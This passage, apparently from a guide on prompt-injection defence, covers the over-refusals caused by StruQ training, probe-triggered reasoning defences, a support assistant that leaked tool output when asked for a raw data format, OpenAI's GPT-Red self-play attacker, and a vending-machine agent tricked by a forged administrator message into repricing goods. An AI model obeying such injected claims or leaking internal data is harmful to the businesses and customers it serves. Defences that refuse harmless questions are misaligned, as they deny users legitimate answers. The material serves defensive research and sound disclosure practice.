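Published repairs can fail in the same way as the filter. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the trained defences StruQ and SecAlign by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, StruQ training raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 0.5% to 6% for the first question and from 4% to 90% for the second. Its accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. Injections in the training data often come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to treat any late text as a likely injection.

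Li and colleagues also added a word common in attacks, such as "override", to harmless requests. This raised false refusals by as much as 50%, while adding technical terms of similar length did not. Counting only successful attacks would not have revealed either fault.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts a false claim of authority | A permission check outside the model | The refund tool looks up the approval itself |
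| The model confuses who is speaking | Stronger separation of sources | Ticket text never enters the shop's own instructions |
| The model recognises the attack but doesn't resist it | Training or intervention at the decision point | The chatbot has to compare each claim with the log before it pays |
| The format of the answer lets internal data out | A check on the output | Customers receive only approved fields |

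For false authority, OpenAI recommends asking what limits a human employee in the same position would have. Companies expect customers to sometimes deceive support staff, so they use software to cap the refunds staff can give. OpenAI also borrows a distinction from conventional security between a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that can do harm. The shop can restrict the sink, though it has to keep the source open so that customers can write to the chatbot.

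The refund tool should therefore take an order number, look up the approvals log and reject any refund above £50 that has no entry. Only supervisors' accounts should be able to add entries. The tester should keep counting attempted refunds after the repair. If the chatbot still attempts refunds in 30% of attack runs, the attacks are still fooling it, and it may promise customers money that the tool won't release.

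Confusion about who is speaking is harder to repair from outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and warnings as useful but not a hard boundary. StruQ goes further by putting instructions and data in separate channels and training the model to obey only the instruction channel. As *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out, this requires retraining and a modified interface, which may be impractical for a deployer that rents a closed model. Such a deployer can at least follow OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, which advises developers to pass untrusted text in user messages rather than in messages with more authority.

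A researcher with access to the model's weights can check whether the separation worked. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how the model represents sources or only teaches it more attack patterns. If a customer's words inside a tool result still register as user text after the repair, the original weakness remains, even if the known attacks now fail.

### Intervening at the decision point

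Dong and colleagues built a repair for models that represent an injection internally but obey it anyway. Before each of the model's turns, their probe estimates the probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns.

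They tested this on six open-weight models, using eight difficult combinations of attack, system prompt and AgentDojo environment. The environments, banking and travel, were ones the probe had not seen in training. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack. These are the results for two of the models:

| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attacks that succeed | Qwen3-8B: ordinary tasks completed | Qwen3.5-27B: attacks that succeed | Qwen3.5-27B: ordinary tasks completed |
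|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 38.8% | 72.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 89.0% |
| General safety reasoning on every turn | 42.5% | 59.9% | 3.8% | 84.1% |
| Anti-injection reasoning on every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Anti-injection reasoning when the probe detects an attack | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

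The general safety reasoning is a control. It also starts the model's reasoning with added text, but on Qwen3-8B it barely reduced the attacks, so the content of the added text evidently matters. Using the probe to decide when to intervene recovered most or all of the lost work. But on Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder did almost as well, and a deployer can add one without access to activations.

The result fits Dong and colleagues' view that these models fail to act on what they detect, but doesn't prove that view. Adding the reasoning on every turn, without the probe, works just as well, and models tend to follow orders that appear in their own reasoning regardless of what they had recognised beforehand.

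Developers can also train the model to make this check itself. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes training a model to list every instruction in its input before judging any of them, then decide whether each one conflicts with the system prompt and explain why. Listing them first is meant to stop the model from overlooking instructions that don't resemble known attacks. This would work better for a command hidden in a ticket than for the customer's false claim that "a supervisor approved this", which the model might not list because it isn't phrased as an instruction.

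### The Quarkslab case

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published in November by the security company Quarkslab, gives an example of a leak through output format. It describes a test of a customer's support assistant before its launch. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant in some way to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and specified only a format for the answer. The second such attempt produced a leak.

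The assistant never revealed its system prompt in more than 200 attempts. But it disclosed the specialised agents that made it up, the tools it used and the data it sent them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff.

El Yadini illustrates the cause with a comparison much like a matched control. Given the same question about an insurance claim, the assistant returns an ordinary reply when it answers in prose and the tool's raw output when it answers in a data format. The assistant's rules covered what customers could ask but not what a permitted answer could contain.

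If 129 attempts in a row failed, the Wilson interval would put the success rate below about 3%, but that limit applies only to the kind of request the testers had been making.

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable repair. A filter that searches for forbidden phrases could fail when an attacker changes the format again, so it's safer to specify what the output may contain. OpenAI's developer guidance applies this principle between the steps of an agent's work, using fixed fields that leave no room for unexpected text. The shop's software could similarly send customers only a written reply, an order number and a refund status, and discard everything else. The shop should also withhold internal documents that the chatbot doesn't need.

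Quarkslab didn't name the customer, and El Yadini demonstrates the flaw on a mock assistant for a health insurer. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini because the testers didn't know which model the customer used. The demonstration therefore shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

### GPT-Red: training against an automated attacker

Developers can also repair a model without diagnosing each failure, by training it against a large supply of attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that the attacker learns through self-play, in which it and the models it attacks train together:

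1. The software picks a task, a defending model and a place for the attack, such as one tool result or an unimportant file. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender a limited number of times and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach, and these earn no reward.
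4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Training adjusts both models, and the cycle repeats.

Rewarding the defender for finishing its task discourages it from refusing everything. The researchers also used many defenders at once, because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of tricks. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

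Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it discovered how to forge reasoning, independently of Ye and colleagues. In a copy of a 2025 public contest, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Part of this lead comes from testing attacks on the target beforehand. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test attacks first. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

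They also tried GPT-Red on two working systems, including an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, took messages from customers and set prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used made-up details to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This problem is similar to the shop's, and a permission check would suit it too, with software confirming the sender's account before any price changes. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and reported in July that it was testing new safeguards.

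The other system was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both tried to trick the agent into leaking data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### What the training changed

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted 95.9% of a set of forged-reasoning attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Better evidence comes from a smaller controlled experiment, in which defenders trained against a self-play attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

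The results on unfamiliar attacks depend on which attacks the researchers count. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back entire datasets and all agentic coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6's success rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though scoring errors made 100% impossible on some of them. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on it in the contest scenarios succeeded. After correcting one scoring error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human attacks from the original contest.

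A rate of 4% per attempt may still be too high for an agent that handles money, because a persistent attacker can try many times.

OpenAI reports that the training left normal capabilities unaffected and didn't make the model refuse legitimate requests by default. It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 perceives roles better or has only memorised more attacks. Its good results on human attacks and new domains suggest that it learned something more general, but only someone with its weights could measure how it represents sources. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, span several turns or seek forbidden content, so GPT-5.6 may have gained less protection against these.

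### When attackers adapt

A repair changes what attackers try next. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Wen and colleagues' late-layer detector caught every attack in one test, but only 48% after an attacker with full access optimised against it.

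*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model of the current kind can prevent every injection. The proof has three parts. Once a model represents instructions and data in the same way, it can't reliably recover where text came from. Untrusted text also feeds into the computation that controls the model's behaviour. And finite training can't cover every possible rewording of an attack. The proof doesn't establish how rare successful attacks can become, and it doesn't apply to a permission check in ordinary code. OpenAI similarly predicts that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

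Ordinary code can also have gaps. If the shop's tool checks each refund separately, a customer can ask for four refunds of £45 on the £180 machine, so the tool should add up all refunds on an order. If the chatbot can also issue vouchers, the attacker may ask for a voucher instead.

The tester should therefore give an automated attacker a description of the repair and have it attack the repaired system at least as many times as before. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle, in which automated attackers search the company's browser agent for flaws so that OpenAI can patch them before criminals use them. The shop should repeat its tests whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change.

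### Publishing what the tester found

Suppose the shop's tester finds that the same false claim works on other companies' chatbots. Publishing the details would help those companies protect themselves, but it would also help dishonest customers.

The usual compromise is responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company first and allows time for a repair. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a study in which researchers followed this practice after recovering hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and also proposed fixes. But telling the companies may not be enough. The researchers found 182 credentials in reasoning data that developers had posted publicly without knowing what it contained, and those developers could replace their credentials only if they heard about the problem.

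Companies may also be slow to act. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok was still leaking users' data in August through a flaw that xAI had learned of in June. Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the company to repair it, but also exposes users until the repair arrives. Repairs to language models can take a long time, because a fault in the model itself may require new training. Other companies' models may share the fault, as they did with forged reasoning, so the finder may have to warn several developers.

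Researchers differ in how much they disclose about their attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, although Wallace and colleagues' paper prints some of its attacks next to the responses of older and newer models. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that attack templates like those in their paper could be misused, but published them for defensive research. El Yadini concealed the customer's identity but explained the technique in full.

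A tester who can explain the chatbot's decision can also publish the cause without the wording of the attack. Other shops can then learn that a chatbot accepts customers' claims of approval, and put the check in the refund tool, without seeing a message that works. The tester can include the success rates and matched controls so that readers can judge the evidence, and send the exact messages privately to the model's developer. Even a general explanation helps attackers somewhat, because they learn from it which kind of lie to try. They would gain little in this case, because customers have always been able to lie about approvals and the repair works even if the attack is known.
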